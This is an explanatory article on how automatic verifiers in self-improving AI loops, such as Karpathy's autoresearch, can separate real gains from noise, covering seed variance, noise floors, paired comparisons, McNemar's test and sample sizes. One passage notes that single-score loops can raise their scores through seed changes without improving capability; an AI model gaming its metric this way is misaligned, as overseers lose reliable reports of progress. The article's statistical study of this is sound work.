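# How automatic verifiers can tell real improvements from noise in self-improving AI loops

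## How chance gets through the accept-or-reject step

A self-improving AI loop changes an AI system, measures the changed system automatically, and keeps the change if the measurement is better. The proposer, usually a language model, suggests changes, and the verifier measures each one and decides whether to keep it. The current version of the system is the incumbent, and the changed version is the candidate. Such a loop can be applied to almost anything that a program can rewrite and score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) lists optimisers that rewrite a language model's instructions, agents that revise their own memories and tools, and searches that rewrite whole programs.

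The simplest verifier uses greedy acceptance, which means it keeps any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent, however small the difference. But scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the change being tested, such as the random seed used in training or the particular questions in a test. Greedy acceptance doesn't separate this noise from real improvement, so over a long run it accepts some changes that scored well by luck along with those that helped.

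### Autoresearch and the seed that counted as an improvement

The best-known loop of this kind is *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026 (Karpathy, 2026). A coding agent edits one file of about 630 lines that trains a small language model, then trains the model for exactly five minutes. It keeps the edit if the score improved, discards it otherwise, and starts again. The score is validation bits per byte, which is roughly how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training, so lower is better. The fixed time limit gives large and small models the same training time and allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The agent may not edit the file that prepares the data and computes the score.

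The autoresearch agent tunes a different and much smaller model, as Kahn (2026) points out in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, so strictly it does not improve itself. Its accept-or-reject step is still the same as in a self-improving loop, in a very simple form. According to Sharon's *How I Built Eval Tools for Karpathy's Autoresearch*, the built-in rule checks only whether the validation score went down, with no estimate of how much that score varies by chance. The schedule also leaves no time to retrain the incumbent, because twelve five-minute runs fill the hour. Each candidate is therefore compared with the score from the incumbent's only run.

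Karpathy published a plot of one session with the code. Its title lists 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements, and Tan reproduces the title and many of the plot's labels in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*. Most of the labels describe ordinary engineering changes, such as a smaller batch of training text per step, a shorter attention window, or a higher learning rate for one set of weights. But a reader in a Hacker News thread that simonpure submitted pointed out that the last kept improvement was labeled "random seed 42 -> 137".

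A random seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as a network's initial weights. Changing it leaves the training recipe unchanged but can change the score by chance. Here the new seed happened to score better than the old one. Greedy acceptance requires only a better score, so it lets such a change through whether or not the agent was looking for one. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) lists seed changes among the known ways that single-score loops raise their scores without improving the underlying capability.

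In notes on a later session, Karpathy reported that neither seed 137 nor a 5% warmup (a short opening phase in which the learning rate climbs to its full value) helped there, though the first session had kept both. The newsletter writer adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, quotes him as saying, "These things are fragile." The warmup is the more worrying of the two because it is a standard technique with a respectable rationale, so someone reading the list of kept changes would have had little reason to doubt it, whereas a seed change is easy to notice. One failed repeat does not prove the warmup useless, though, because the later session tested it on different code and that test was noisy too.

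These two cases contrast with a much larger success. Karpathy left the agent to tune a somewhat bigger model for two days, and it tried about 700 changes. According to VentureBeat, roughly 20 of them carried over to larger models, and together they cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%, on a project that Karpathy had thought was well tuned. This is good evidence that the changes together were a real improvement, because the larger models weren't used to choose them. If all 20 had been chosen by luck, they would on average have saved no time on the larger models. But the test doesn't show that each change helped, since a group of 12 useful changes and eight with no effect would also pass.

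### True scores, measured scores and two kinds of error

A candidate's true score is the average it would get over endless repetitions, each with new random choices and new test material. The verifier has only a measured score, which is the true score plus an error that varies between measurements. The measured gain is therefore the true gain plus the candidate's error minus the incumbent's error.

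The standard error is the standard deviation that a measured value would show over many repetitions, and it indicates how far a measurement typically is from the truth. If a system truly answers 70% of questions correctly, its score on a test of 100 randomly drawn questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Averaging several independent measurements divides the standard error by the square root of their number. Subtracting one independent measurement from another with the same standard error multiplies it by √2, because both errors enter the difference.

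A statistical test of a measured gain starts from the null hypothesis that the change has no effect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language models, measured the noise floor, the spread in results that comes from "doing nothing at all", by training the same recipe repeatedly and varying only the seed. The paper compares this to measuring one object twice to learn the precision of the ruler. The p-value of a gain is the probability that a change with no effect would produce a measured gain at least that large. It is not the probability that the change is useless, which also depends on how often the proposer suggests useful changes.

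An autoresearch run on a laptop shows the calculation at work. The New Guard, a technology blog, let an agent run 94 experiments overnight. After about 60 of them had landed within 0.005 bits per byte of the starting point, the agent trained one configuration with a different seed and put the noise floor at ±0.005. It then kept a change, the removal of weight decay, that had improved the score by 0.003. If 0.005 is one standard deviation of a single run, the difference between two runs has a standard error of 0.0071, and pure chance yields a gain of 0.003 or more about 34% of the time. If ±0.005 instead marks two standard deviations, the figure is still 20%. (Both figures assume that errors follow the normal, bell-shaped curve, as do the percentages in the next two paragraphs.)

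A verifier can wrongly accept a candidate that is no better than the incumbent (a false acceptance) or wrongly reject one that is better. A rule's power is the probability that it accepts a true improvement of a given size. When the verifier measures both versions afresh, greedy acceptance is equivalent to accepting any p-value below 0.5, so it accepts half of all changes that do nothing. Its power is high, at 84% for a change whose true gain equals one standard error of the difference. Requiring a p-value below 0.05 lowers these rates to 5% and 26%, respectively. A stricter rule therefore rejects more real improvements unless the measurements also become more precise.

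Some false acceptances also do damage. If a candidate is truly one standard error worse than the incumbent, greedy acceptance still lets it in about 16% of the time, whenever the measurement errs upwards by more than that amount. Hu and Tang calculate that in these accepted cases the measurement overstates the candidate's performance by 1.53 standard errors on average, so the log records a loss of one standard error as a gain of about half of one.

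### A hundred changes that do nothing

Suppose a proposer makes 100 changes to a baseline and none has any effect. Each measured score is then an independent draw from the same distribution. The number of changes that greedy acceptance keeps depends on how the loop records scores.

Suppose a loop tests 100 changes that have no real effect, and the verifier measures both the incumbent and the candidate afresh at every step. The candidate scores higher half the time, so the loop keeps about 50 changes. If measurement errors are normal and a single measurement has standard deviation σ, the kept changes show an average gain of 1.13σ, and the gains in the log add up to about 56σ even though nothing improved. It is easy to see that these gains are not real, because the log also contains 100 fresh measurements of the incumbent, and they show no upward trend.

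Autoresearch works in the other way: the incumbent's old score stands until something beats it. To enter the log, a change must now score higher than the baseline and every earlier candidate, which is to say that it must set a record. Consider change number *i*. Together with the baseline and its predecessors it makes *i* + 1 scores, and since all of them come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest. The chance of a record is therefore 1/(*i* + 1). Adding these chances over the 100 changes gives

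1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2.

The argument holds for any distribution, not just a bell curve, as long as the draws are independent and there are no ties. The number of records has a standard deviation of about 1.9 across runs, so a typical log contains two to six improvements. A log contains no improvements only if the baseline is the best of all 101 draws, which happens in about one run in a hundred.

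The size of the apparent gain depends on the shape of the noise. If the errors are normal, the apparent gain is the expected maximum of a set of normal draws, which Hu and Tang also use to model choosing the best of several candidates. They give 1.03σ for 4 draws and 1.77σ for 16. For 101 draws, it is 2.5σ.

| Changes tried, none with any effect | Expected number kept | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the true level |
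|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.59 |
| 25 | 2.9 | 1.98 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 2.26 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.51 |

Keeping the old score cuts the false acceptances from 50 to about four, because an incumbent with a lucky score is hard to beat. It also makes the remaining ones far more convincing, because they resemble the progress made in tuning a real system, with quick gains at first and diminishing returns later. The recorded best can only rise. About half of the false improvements arrive within the first ten changes, and the rest come at ever longer intervals. Their average size also shrinks, from 1.1σ for a record at the first change to a little over a third of σ for one near the hundredth. Each improvement is also tied to a specific edit, and it is seldom hard to think of a reason why that edit would have helped.

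Real optimisation logs show this pattern. *Rehearse* (2026) examines logs from AutoSOTA, an automated optimisation system, in which the share of modifications that improved the metric fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onwards. The mean size of a successful improvement fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. Progress and luck both produce such a decline, so the decline alone cannot distinguish them. The success rate itself is more informative, but only if the reader knows what each modification was compared with. If each had to beat the best score so far, noise alone would give one success in seven at the sixth attempt and fewer later, far below the observed 43%. If each only had to beat a fresh measurement of its predecessor, noise alone would give 50%, which is above the observed rate.

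### Reading a real log against the noise-only count

The same sum offers a rough check on any loop that doesn't re-measure old scores. For the 83 experiments in Karpathy's plot, noise alone would yield about four kept changes, give or take two, and the loop kept 15. On the bigger version of the project, Tan reports 29 kept changes from 276 experiments, where noise would yield about five. Neither result looks like pure luck. Sharon got six improvements from 700 autoresearch experiments but had no confidence in any of them. If all 700 changes had no effect, the expected number of records would be 6.1. The count therefore gives no reason to think any of the six were real, though some may have been, since many proposals make a system worse and a harmful change is less likely to set a record than one that does nothing.

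The total gain can be checked in a similar way. One overnight session of 126 experiments lowered Karpathy's score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. VentureBeat reports that a user asked whether a drop of that size meant anything, and Karpathy replied that the gains were "real and substantial". The best of 127 noise-only scores would lie about 2.6 standard deviations below the true level, so luck could explain the whole drop of 0.028 only if single runs had a standard deviation of about 0.011. That is twice the noise that The New Guard measured, though on other hardware and with a smaller model. With a standard deviation of 0.005, luck would account for 0.013, a little under half of the drop. Karpathy was probably right about the total, even though at least one of the kept changes in the earlier plot was only a new seed.

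Real gains let more false ones through, so subtracting four from 15 does not show that 11 of the changes in that plot were real. When a candidate is better by much more than the noise, the loop keeps it whether its own measurement was lucky or not, and its score becomes the new mark to beat. That score is an ordinary draw rather than the luckiest of many, so the next idle change again has an even chance of beating it. Suppose that every tenth change in a run of 100 brings a large real gain and the other 90 do nothing. Each stretch of nine idle changes produces 1.9 records on average, so the ten stretches together produce about 19. The loop therefore keeps about 29 changes, and about two thirds of them are luck, even though the loop is making excellent progress.

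In a case this tidy, the real gains stand out by their size. In the laptop run, narrowing the attention window to an eighth of the context improved the score from 1.1124 to 1.0985, a gain of 0.014 and nearly three times the noise floor the agent had found. The list of kept changes also includes removing weight decay, for a gain of 0.003, but one run is not enough to tell whether that change belongs there. Prime Intellect, a company that benchmarks AI agents on speeding up the training of a small GPT model, has the same problem. It says one reason its results vary so much is seed noise, which is hard to tell from improvement.

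## Decide what is being accepted and measure how much its score varies

How much a score varies by chance depends on what the loop keeps. Some loops keep a trained model and reuse its exact weights. Autoresearch keeps a recipe (the code and settings that train a model), and people then use it to train other models. Other loops keep an agent (a model with its instructions and tools) that samples a new output on each attempt. In each case, the true score is an average over whatever will differ in later use, so the verifier must vary the same things in its tests.

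| What the loop keeps | What differs in later use | What the test must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen model with fixed answers | The questions | New test items |
| A training recipe | The questions, and the random choices in each new training run | New training runs with new seeds, each scored on enough items |
| An agent that samples its outputs | The questions and the sampled outputs | New test items, with several attempts at each |

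The first two rows follow the distinction in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) between a frozen checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) and a training procedure. Hu and Tang study loops that rewrite a fixed model's instructions, which need no new training runs. The only sample size in their error formula is the number of items, *n*. The variance of a measured gain is *v*/*n*, with *v* between about 0.03 and 0.2 in their runs. The standard error is therefore 4 to 11 percentage points with 16 items and 1 to 3 points with 256.

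### A better model from an unchanged recipe

The Greek fine-tuning experiment in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* shows how much scores can vary between models trained with the same recipe. Three training runs that differed only in their seed produced models that scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 items. Each model always chose its most likely next word, so none of the variation came from sampling.

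Suppose a loop's incumbent is the model that scored 68.7 and its candidate is the one that scored 76.4. The candidate leads by 7.7 points, while the paper's estimate of the error from the choice of items is ±3.4. A larger test would very probably confirm the lead, so a verifier choosing a model to deploy would be right to accept the candidate. But both models came from the same recipe, so the lead is not evidence that the recipe has improved.

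This is also why the new seed in Karpathy's log can't count as an improvement to the recipe. A recipe's true score is its average over seeds, and choosing a different seed doesn't change that average.

Testing on more items can make this mistake more likely, because a more precise test detects differences between individual models that the recipe didn't cause. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed, using a test that accounts for noise from the choice of questions but not from the training run. On one question-answering benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than expected by chance. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, fewer did. An item-based p-value can therefore be too small or too large when a verifier uses it to judge a recipe.

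### Where the variation comes from

A training run usually starts from random weights and reads its data in a random order. An appendix to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training a 300-million-parameter model five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss (the model's prediction error, so lower is better) was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. If the two sources contributed independently, varying both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Five runs are too few to rule that out, but the figures suggest that either source alone can produce most of the variation, so fixing one of them may barely reduce it. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) had already separated the effects of the two sources by training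 with every combination of a set of weight seeds and a set of data-order seeds.

The stopping point also affects a run's score, because scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. *Signal and Noise* (2025) averages the last several checkpoints of each run before computing the spread between runs, to keep this fluctuation out of its estimate of seed noise.

Sampled outputs can vary much more in score than trained models do. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026), one model wrote software tests for the same program five times, and the tests caught 69, 168, 50, 62 and 65 planted defects. A verifier that gave this model and an identical copy one attempt each could have recorded the copy as catching over 100 more defects.

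Some variation comes from the machine. Computers round arithmetic results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and some kernels (the low-level routines that run on a graphics chip) don't fix that order. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026) lists hardware, kernels and system execution among the reasons a fixed model's benchmark score varies. Scores also vary when a loop limits training by time, as autoresearch does with its five-minute runs, because a busy machine completes fewer training steps. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), whose loop tunes spacecraft controllers, guards against slowed runs by discarding any repeat whose training loss is more than twice the original's.

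Other choices shift the score without being random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items, equivalent wordings of a prompt and repeated attempts as random, so averaging over more of them reduces their error. The sampling temperature (a setting for how random the outputs are) and the scoring method are fixed choices. Repeated attempts at one temperature don't show what the score would be at another, and the paper recommends separately reporting how much the score changes with temperature.

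### More test items cannot replace more training runs

Suppose that the verifier trains a recipe *R* times, tests every resulting model on the same *n* items, and allows *m* attempts at each item. A standard model of the average score gives it the variance

σ²(run)/*R* + σ²(item)/*n* + σ²(run × item)/(*Rn*) + σ²(attempt)/(*Rnm*).

The first term measures how much models differ in overall ability, the second how much items differ in difficulty, the third how much a model's relative performance depends on the item, and the fourth how much sampled outputs vary. Increasing *n* shrinks every term except the first, so even with unlimited items the variance is still σ²(run)/*R*, which only more training runs reduce.

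In the Greek experiment, the spread between runs was 4.4 points. If its ±3.4 points for items is the usual 95% margin, items contributed a standard error of about 1.7. One run on 1,000 items then has a total standard error of √(4.4² + 1.7²), or 4.7 points. Using ten times as many items would only reduce that to 4.4, while four runs on the original items would reduce it to 2.8 or less. With 16 runs it would be at most about 2.0, and items would by then cause most of the remaining error, so the number of runs and the number of items both have to grow eventually. The paper calculates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs of each version, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40, both of which were beyond the experiment's budget.

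If a model's sampled answers are independent across attempts and questions, a verifier can measure the variation on each question separately and combine the results. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five attempts at each, this estimate had a variance about 500 times smaller than one based on the spread of the five total scores. The method doesn't carry over to variation between training runs, because a training seed affects all of a model's answers together. In the Greek experiment, the low-scoring model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of items, against 3% and 10% for the other two. Errors shared across items in this way don't average out, so the verifier has to compare whole runs.

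The opposite mistake is to rerun a model on fixed items and treat the small spread in its scores as the whole error. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports that one model run with three seeds at temperature zero had a standard deviation below 0.5 points on every task measured. The paper warns against using this figure to judge whether two models differ, because it excludes variation from the choice of items, which the paper describes as the largest source of uncertainty.

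A factor that explains little of the variance in single-item scores can explain most of the variance in their average. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributed about 1% of the variance in item-level results to repeating a whole evaluation and left about a quarter unexplained. If run effects make up 1% of the variance in one system's single-item scores and the other 99% is independent between items, averaging over 1,000 items divides the 99% by 1,000 but leaves the 1% unchanged. Run effects then make up about 91% of the variance in the average.

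### Giles Thomas's seven extra runs

In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Giles Thomas (2026) measured this kind of variation for a 163-million-parameter language model. Thomas had tried a series of changes to the training recipe, one run each, and six of them lowered the test loss by 0.013 to 0.090. To test whether gains of that size could be luck, Thomas ran the unchanged recipe seven more times. Each run took nearly three and a half hours and cost more than $50.

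The first extra run repeated the baseline with the same seed, on a different machine and more than a month later. It gave the same loss to six decimal places, 3.691526, and the two models' weights were identical bit for bit. The other six runs were three pairs that differed in which random choices changed. Two runs changed both the initial weights and the randomness during training, two changed only the training randomness, and two changed only the initial weights. Each row below adds one comparison run to a pair.

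| What varied | Test losses | Published standard deviation | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and training | 3.6915, 3.6735, 3.6536 | 0.0155 | 0.0190 |
| Training only | 3.6915, 3.6814, 3.6805 | 0.0087 | 0.0061 |
| Initial weights only | 3.6814, 3.6739, 3.6643 | 0.0121 | 0.0085 |

The figures in the last column were calculated with the usual formula for a sample, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs minus one. The first published figure was calculated by dividing by the number of runs, as a footnote in the post acknowledges. The other two published figures match the square root of the sum without any division, which looks like a mistake.

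Thomas has too few runs to support the conclusion that most of the noise comes from the initial weights. In the recalculated figures, the largest variance is about ten times the smallest, but with three runs in each group, that ratio would have to exceed 39 to be significant at the 5% level, even if the groups shared no runs.

It is more certain that the original baseline run was unlucky, which made every change in the series look better than it was. The baseline's loss was the worst of the seven distinct results, which averaged 3.674. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, had appeared to improve the loss by 0.014, but measured against the average it made the loss worse by 0.004. Scheduling the learning rate still improved the loss, but by 0.072 rather than 0.090. These corrections are rough because some of the seven runs share random choices and each change still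 has only one run.

### How far seed noise differs between metrics and systems

Researchers knew about seed variance well before language models began tuning their own training code. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, varied one source of randomness at a time across 200 seeds on five tasks. Resampling the data caused the most variation. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the data order. The combined variation was comparable to the gains that papers were reporting.

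Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier with each of 10,000 random seeds and got accuracies from 89.01% to 90.83%. The standard deviation was 0.23 points, and a bell curve with that spread would give nearly the same range over 10,000 draws. A search over seeds can therefore find an impressive score even if no seed is inherently better than the others. With 50 seeds and pretrained models on the larger ImageNet dataset, the range was about half a point.

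In more recent results on language models, the variation between seeds depends heavily on the metric. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds, with and without a first phase of artificial data. The baseline's average over several benchmarks was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the extra phase raised it by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. One seed would have been enough to show the average gain but could have given the wrong sign for grammar. In the Greek experiment, too, accuracy varied by 7.7 points across seeds while the share of reasoning written in Greek stayed the same. A verifier therefore needs a separate noise floor for each metric it uses to make decisions.

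Robot experiments show that retesting a model and retraining it measure different sources of variation. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot-arm controllers, the outcome changed on retest at 40 of 120 object placements. One type of controller also varied greatly between training seeds. With 100 demonstrations, one seed succeeded in six of ten trials, while another failed all ten and failed all ten again on retest. With 200 demonstrations, the second seed did better than the first, but its score fell from seven to two on a retest six days later. Repeated trials of one trained controller would have revealed the variation between retests but not the variation between seeds.

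A noise floor measured on one setup may also be wrong for another. The New Guard's laptop run suggested a noise floor of about 0.005 bits per byte for autoresearch. *AutoScientists* (2026), which ran teams of agents on the same training task, repeated five configurations with new seeds and estimated a standard deviation of about 0.0007. Its experiments started from a score of 0.998, almost the same as the starting score in Karpathy's overnight session. If the smaller figure also applies to Karpathy's session, picking the best of 127 scores that differed only by noise would account for only about 0.002 of the 0.028 improvement. That would support Karpathy's claim that the total gain was real much more strongly than the laptop figure did.

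### Why fixing one seed hides noise

Giving every run the same seed makes scores repeatable but hides how much they vary between seeds. A noise floor calculated from Thomas's original run and its identical rerun would be zero, yet another seed lowered the loss by 0.038 without any change to the recipe. Rerunning the program with a fixed seed returns the same draw from the distribution, so *R* in the variance formula remains 1 however many times it runs. A candidate that scored well by luck will also pass any confirmation run that reuses its seed.

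A shared seed also does not guarantee that two versions get the same random draws. Thomas notes that adding bias terms to a model's attention layers changes the order in which the program uses its random numbers, so the new version starts from different weights even with the same seed. Wang calls seed fixing "brittle" because it works only on exactly the same model. Every candidate is a changed version, so the verifier may be comparing two separate draws even when the seeds match.

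In interactive tasks, fixing the simulator seed may not make outcomes repeatable. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026), on automatic improvement of robot policies, found that 22 of 100 fixed-seed episodes changed outcome in a rerun. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), outcomes differed across three runs of one robot policy on 39% to 60% of simulator seeds. Also seeding the policy's sampling made outcomes match on all 100 seeds in a check. The researchers still left the sampling random in their main experiments, because a deployed policy is random too and any intervention changes every state that follows it.

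Fixed seeds help find bugs, and giving both versions the same long list of seeds can make a comparison fairer. To measure the noise, Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible. Averaging over runs can't remove the error from a fixed choice that they all share.

### Measuring the noise floor

A verifier can measure the noise floor before it judges any candidate:

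1. Choose the object that the loop will keep, and list what will vary when people use it.
2. Run the unchanged incumbent several times through the same training and scoring steps that candidates will go through, with fresh random choices each time.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of the scores, dividing by the number of runs minus one, and an interval for that estimate.
4. Pass pairs of these runs through the acceptance rule as if one of them were a candidate, and count how many it accepts.
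5. Repeat the measurement when the system changes.

The interval in step 3 matters because an estimate of spread from only a few runs is very imprecise. For the Greek experiment's three runs, the estimated spread is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The table gives the 95% interval for other numbers of runs, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Runs of the incumbent | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
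|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 |

Ten runs seem a reasonable minimum where training takes little compute. Where it takes a lot, the verifier should at least assume more variation than the point estimate. The assumption that scores follow a bell curve can also fail. Two of the Greek runs were almost equal and the third was far below them, which looks more like an occasional breakdown than ordinary scatter. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* reports the number of baseline runs with every result for this reason, and reruns its best candidates on new seeds.

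*AutoScientists* avoids separate calibration runs. When a candidate's gain is too small to trust, the system runs that candidate again with a second seed and saves both scores. From *k* such pairs, it estimates the standard deviation of one run as √(Σ*d*²/(2*k*)), where *d* is the difference between the two scores in a pair. Using differences within pairs keeps real differences between candidates out of the estimate. The system starts using the estimate after three pairs and freezes it after five, when the true standard deviation could still be about 2.5 times as large. The estimate could also be biased in either direction, because the pairs come only from candidates whose first score fell in a narrow band above the incumbent's.

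The self-comparison in step 4 tests the whole acceptance procedure. *Masked Erosion* (2026) calculates that greedy acceptance should accept an identical copy with probability (1 − π)/2, where π is the chance of a tie. If 20% of comparisons are ties, it should accept 40% of copies. A much higher or lower rate would suggest a fault in the setup, such as candidates always running on a less busy machine. Hu and Tang cite a similar audit that checks self-training gains against a measured null.

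Self-comparison also shows how many individual results change when the system hasn't. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026), changing one number in a robot policy fixed 12 of 64 block-stacking episodes and broke 12 others. Those 24 episodes are 38% of the total, which is within the range of 28% to 58% that differed between pairs of runs with unchanged weights in this study and a companion one. Someone looking only at the repaired episodes might have thought the edit had a real effect.

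Runs repeated back to back can still miss slow changes. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* reports eleven rounds of running the same code, in which the success rate spanned a range of 14.5 points. Ordinary sampling error would have produced a range of about 9 points, or somewhat more after allowing for repeated seeds. The paper found no trend over time and identified no cause. A verifier that compares today's candidate with last week's incumbent should therefore spread its noise-floor runs over a similar period.

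Any change to the model, the scoring code or the hardware can make the old figure obsolete. *TRACE* (2026), a study of robots that follow a moving target, repeated an April evaluation in September, after the code had changed, and only 74.6% of episodes had the same outcome. The loop's own accepted changes can also alter the noise. For instance, a higher learning rate may raise the average score but make training less stable, so the next candidate is compared with an incumbent whose scores vary more than the recorded noise floor suggests.

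## Compare the old and new versions on the same cases, with enough of them

If a verifier tests the old and new versions on different questions, one may score higher partly because it happened to get easier questions. A paired comparison, which tests both versions on the same questions, removes much of this noise because a hard question tends to lower both scores. With the same number of answers, it can be several times as precise as testing each version on its own set.

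### How pairing reduces the error

On a test with right-or-wrong items, let *D* be +1 if only the candidate gets an item right, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 if they both succeed or both fail. An item on which exactly one version succeeds is a discordant pair. If *b* is the probability of +1 and *c* the probability of −1, the true gain is *d* = *b* − *c* and the disagreement rate is *q* = *b* + *c*. The square of *D* is 1 on discordant pairs and 0 on all other items, so its average is *q*. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives *q* − *d*² for one item. The measured gain over *n* independently drawn items therefore has variance

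(*q* − *d*²)/*n*.

With separate sets of *n* items, the two versions' errors are independent and their variances add up. If the versions truly answer shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of questions correctly, the variance of the measured gain is

[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*n*.

An old version might be right on 70% of items and a new version on 72%, with the two disagreeing on 10%. The variance of the measured difference in accuracy is then about 0.10/*n* if both are tested on the same *n* items and 0.41/*n* if each is tested on its own *n* items. With 1,000 items, the standard errors are 1.0 and 2.0 percentage points, so separate sets would have to be about four times as large to match the precision of a shared set.

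Testing both versions on the same items helps more when they disagree less often. Two unrelated systems with these accuracies would disagree on about 41% of items, and pairing them would gain nothing. The new version is usually a small edit of the old one, so the two tend to succeed on the same items. Random sampling of outputs reduces the advantage of pairing, because even an identical copy will succeed on some items that the original failed. Averaging several attempts at each item restores part of it.

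### An exact test that counts discordant pairs

McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs. If the two versions are equally good, each of these pairs is equally likely to favour either version. The one-sided p-value is therefore the probability that a fair coin, tossed once per discordant pair, lands heads at least as many times as the candidate wins.

For example, suppose that on 200 items both versions are right on 135 and both are wrong on 45. The candidate alone is right on 15 and the incumbent alone on 5, so the candidate scores 75% and the incumbent 70%. If the versions were equally good, each of the 20 items where they differ would be like a fair coin flip. Of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways 20 flips can land, 21,700 have 15 or more heads, so the p-value is 0.021. A verifier that kept only the two totals and treated them as separate samples would get a p-value of about 0.13.

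The same totals can come from two versions that disagree on more items. If the candidate fixed 40 items and broke 30, the scores would still be 75% and 70%, but the p-value would be 0.14. The verifier therefore has to save the result for every item.

A test with too few items may be unable to accept any new version, however good. If the new version wins on four items and loses on none, the one-sided p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625, so a test at the 5% level needs at least five items where exactly one version is right. With 16 items and a 10% chance of such a disagreement on each, the chance of getting five or more is under 2%. In Hu and Tang's loops, a 5% McNemar test gave up most of the available gain on TREC, a question-classification task. Small test sets probably contributed, since some had only 16 items. Hu and Tang also point out that the test's error rate holds only for a single candidate,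 fixed in advance, on fresh items.

### Continuous scores and shared seeds

For scores such as a loss or an average over several attempts, which are not simply right or wrong, the verifier can subtract the incumbent's score from the candidate's on each item and analyse the differences. If the differences over *n* items have mean *D̄* and standard deviation *s*, the standard error of *D̄* is *s*/√*n*. A paired t-test divides *D̄* by that standard error and compares the result with a t distribution, which is wider than the normal curve when *n* is small.

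If each version's scores have standard deviation σ and the two versions' scores on the same case have correlation ρ, the difference between their scores on a case has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.9 cuts this variance to a tenth of what it would be if the versions were scored on separate cases, while a negative correlation increases it.

To compare two training recipes, a verifier pairs whole runs, one of each recipe with the same seed. Sharing seeds helps only if a seed that gives unusually good results with one recipe tends to do so with the other. This is plausible for a change that keeps the same random draws, such as a new learning rate, but less so for a change to the network's structure that alters them.

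In the 3-billion-parameter experiment with artificial data, the extra training phase raised the average score by nearly the same amount with each of the three seeds. The mean gain was 1.8 points, with a standard error of 0.07 when the runs are paired by seed and 0.18 when they are treated as two independent groups. Three pairs are too few to measure the correlation well, but pairing clearly did not make the estimate less precise here.

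AI agents have discovered this method themselves. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which agents tried to train a small GPT model in fewer steps. The company deliberately did not tell the agents that the loss varies slightly even when a recipe is repeated with the same seed. In 42 runs, the agents discovered this variation and found that it was much smaller than the variation between seeds. Several models then changed their early tests to compare recipes on the same seeds, which let them detect smaller differences with the same amount of compute.

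That small variation between identical reruns is only a lower limit on the noise. A changed recipe can respond differently to the same seed, so a gain on one shared seed may disappear when averaged over many. The verifier should estimate *s* from the differences between candidate and incumbent over several seeds, not from reruns of the incumbent alone.

### How many items or runs a comparison needs

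A verifier can work out the size of a test before running it. Let δ be the true gain that it wants to detect and *v* the variance of one paired difference. The test accepts a measured gain above *z*(α) standard errors, where α is the false-acceptance rate for a change with no effect. To accept a true gain of δ with the desired power, δ must lie a further *z*(power) standard errors above that threshold. Since the standard error is √(*v*/*n*), the required number of items is

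*n* = (*z*(α) + *z*(power))² × *v*/δ².

For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.645 and 0.842, and the square of their sum is 6.18. With a variance of 0.1 per item, detecting a 2-point gain takes 6.18 × 0.1/0.02², or about 1,550 items. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many items.

| True gain | Same items, *v* = 0.05 | Same items, *v* = 0.1 | Same items, *v* = 0.2 | Separate items for each version, both about 70% correct |
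|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,100 | 6,200 | 12,400 | 26,000 |
| 2 points | 770 | 1,550 | 3,100 | 6,500 |
| 5 points | 120 | 250 | 500 | 1,040 |

These figures use the normal approximation. The exact McNemar test requires somewhat more items, especially in the bottom row. The disagreement rate is unknown at first, so the verifier has to estimate it from earlier candidates or a pilot test.

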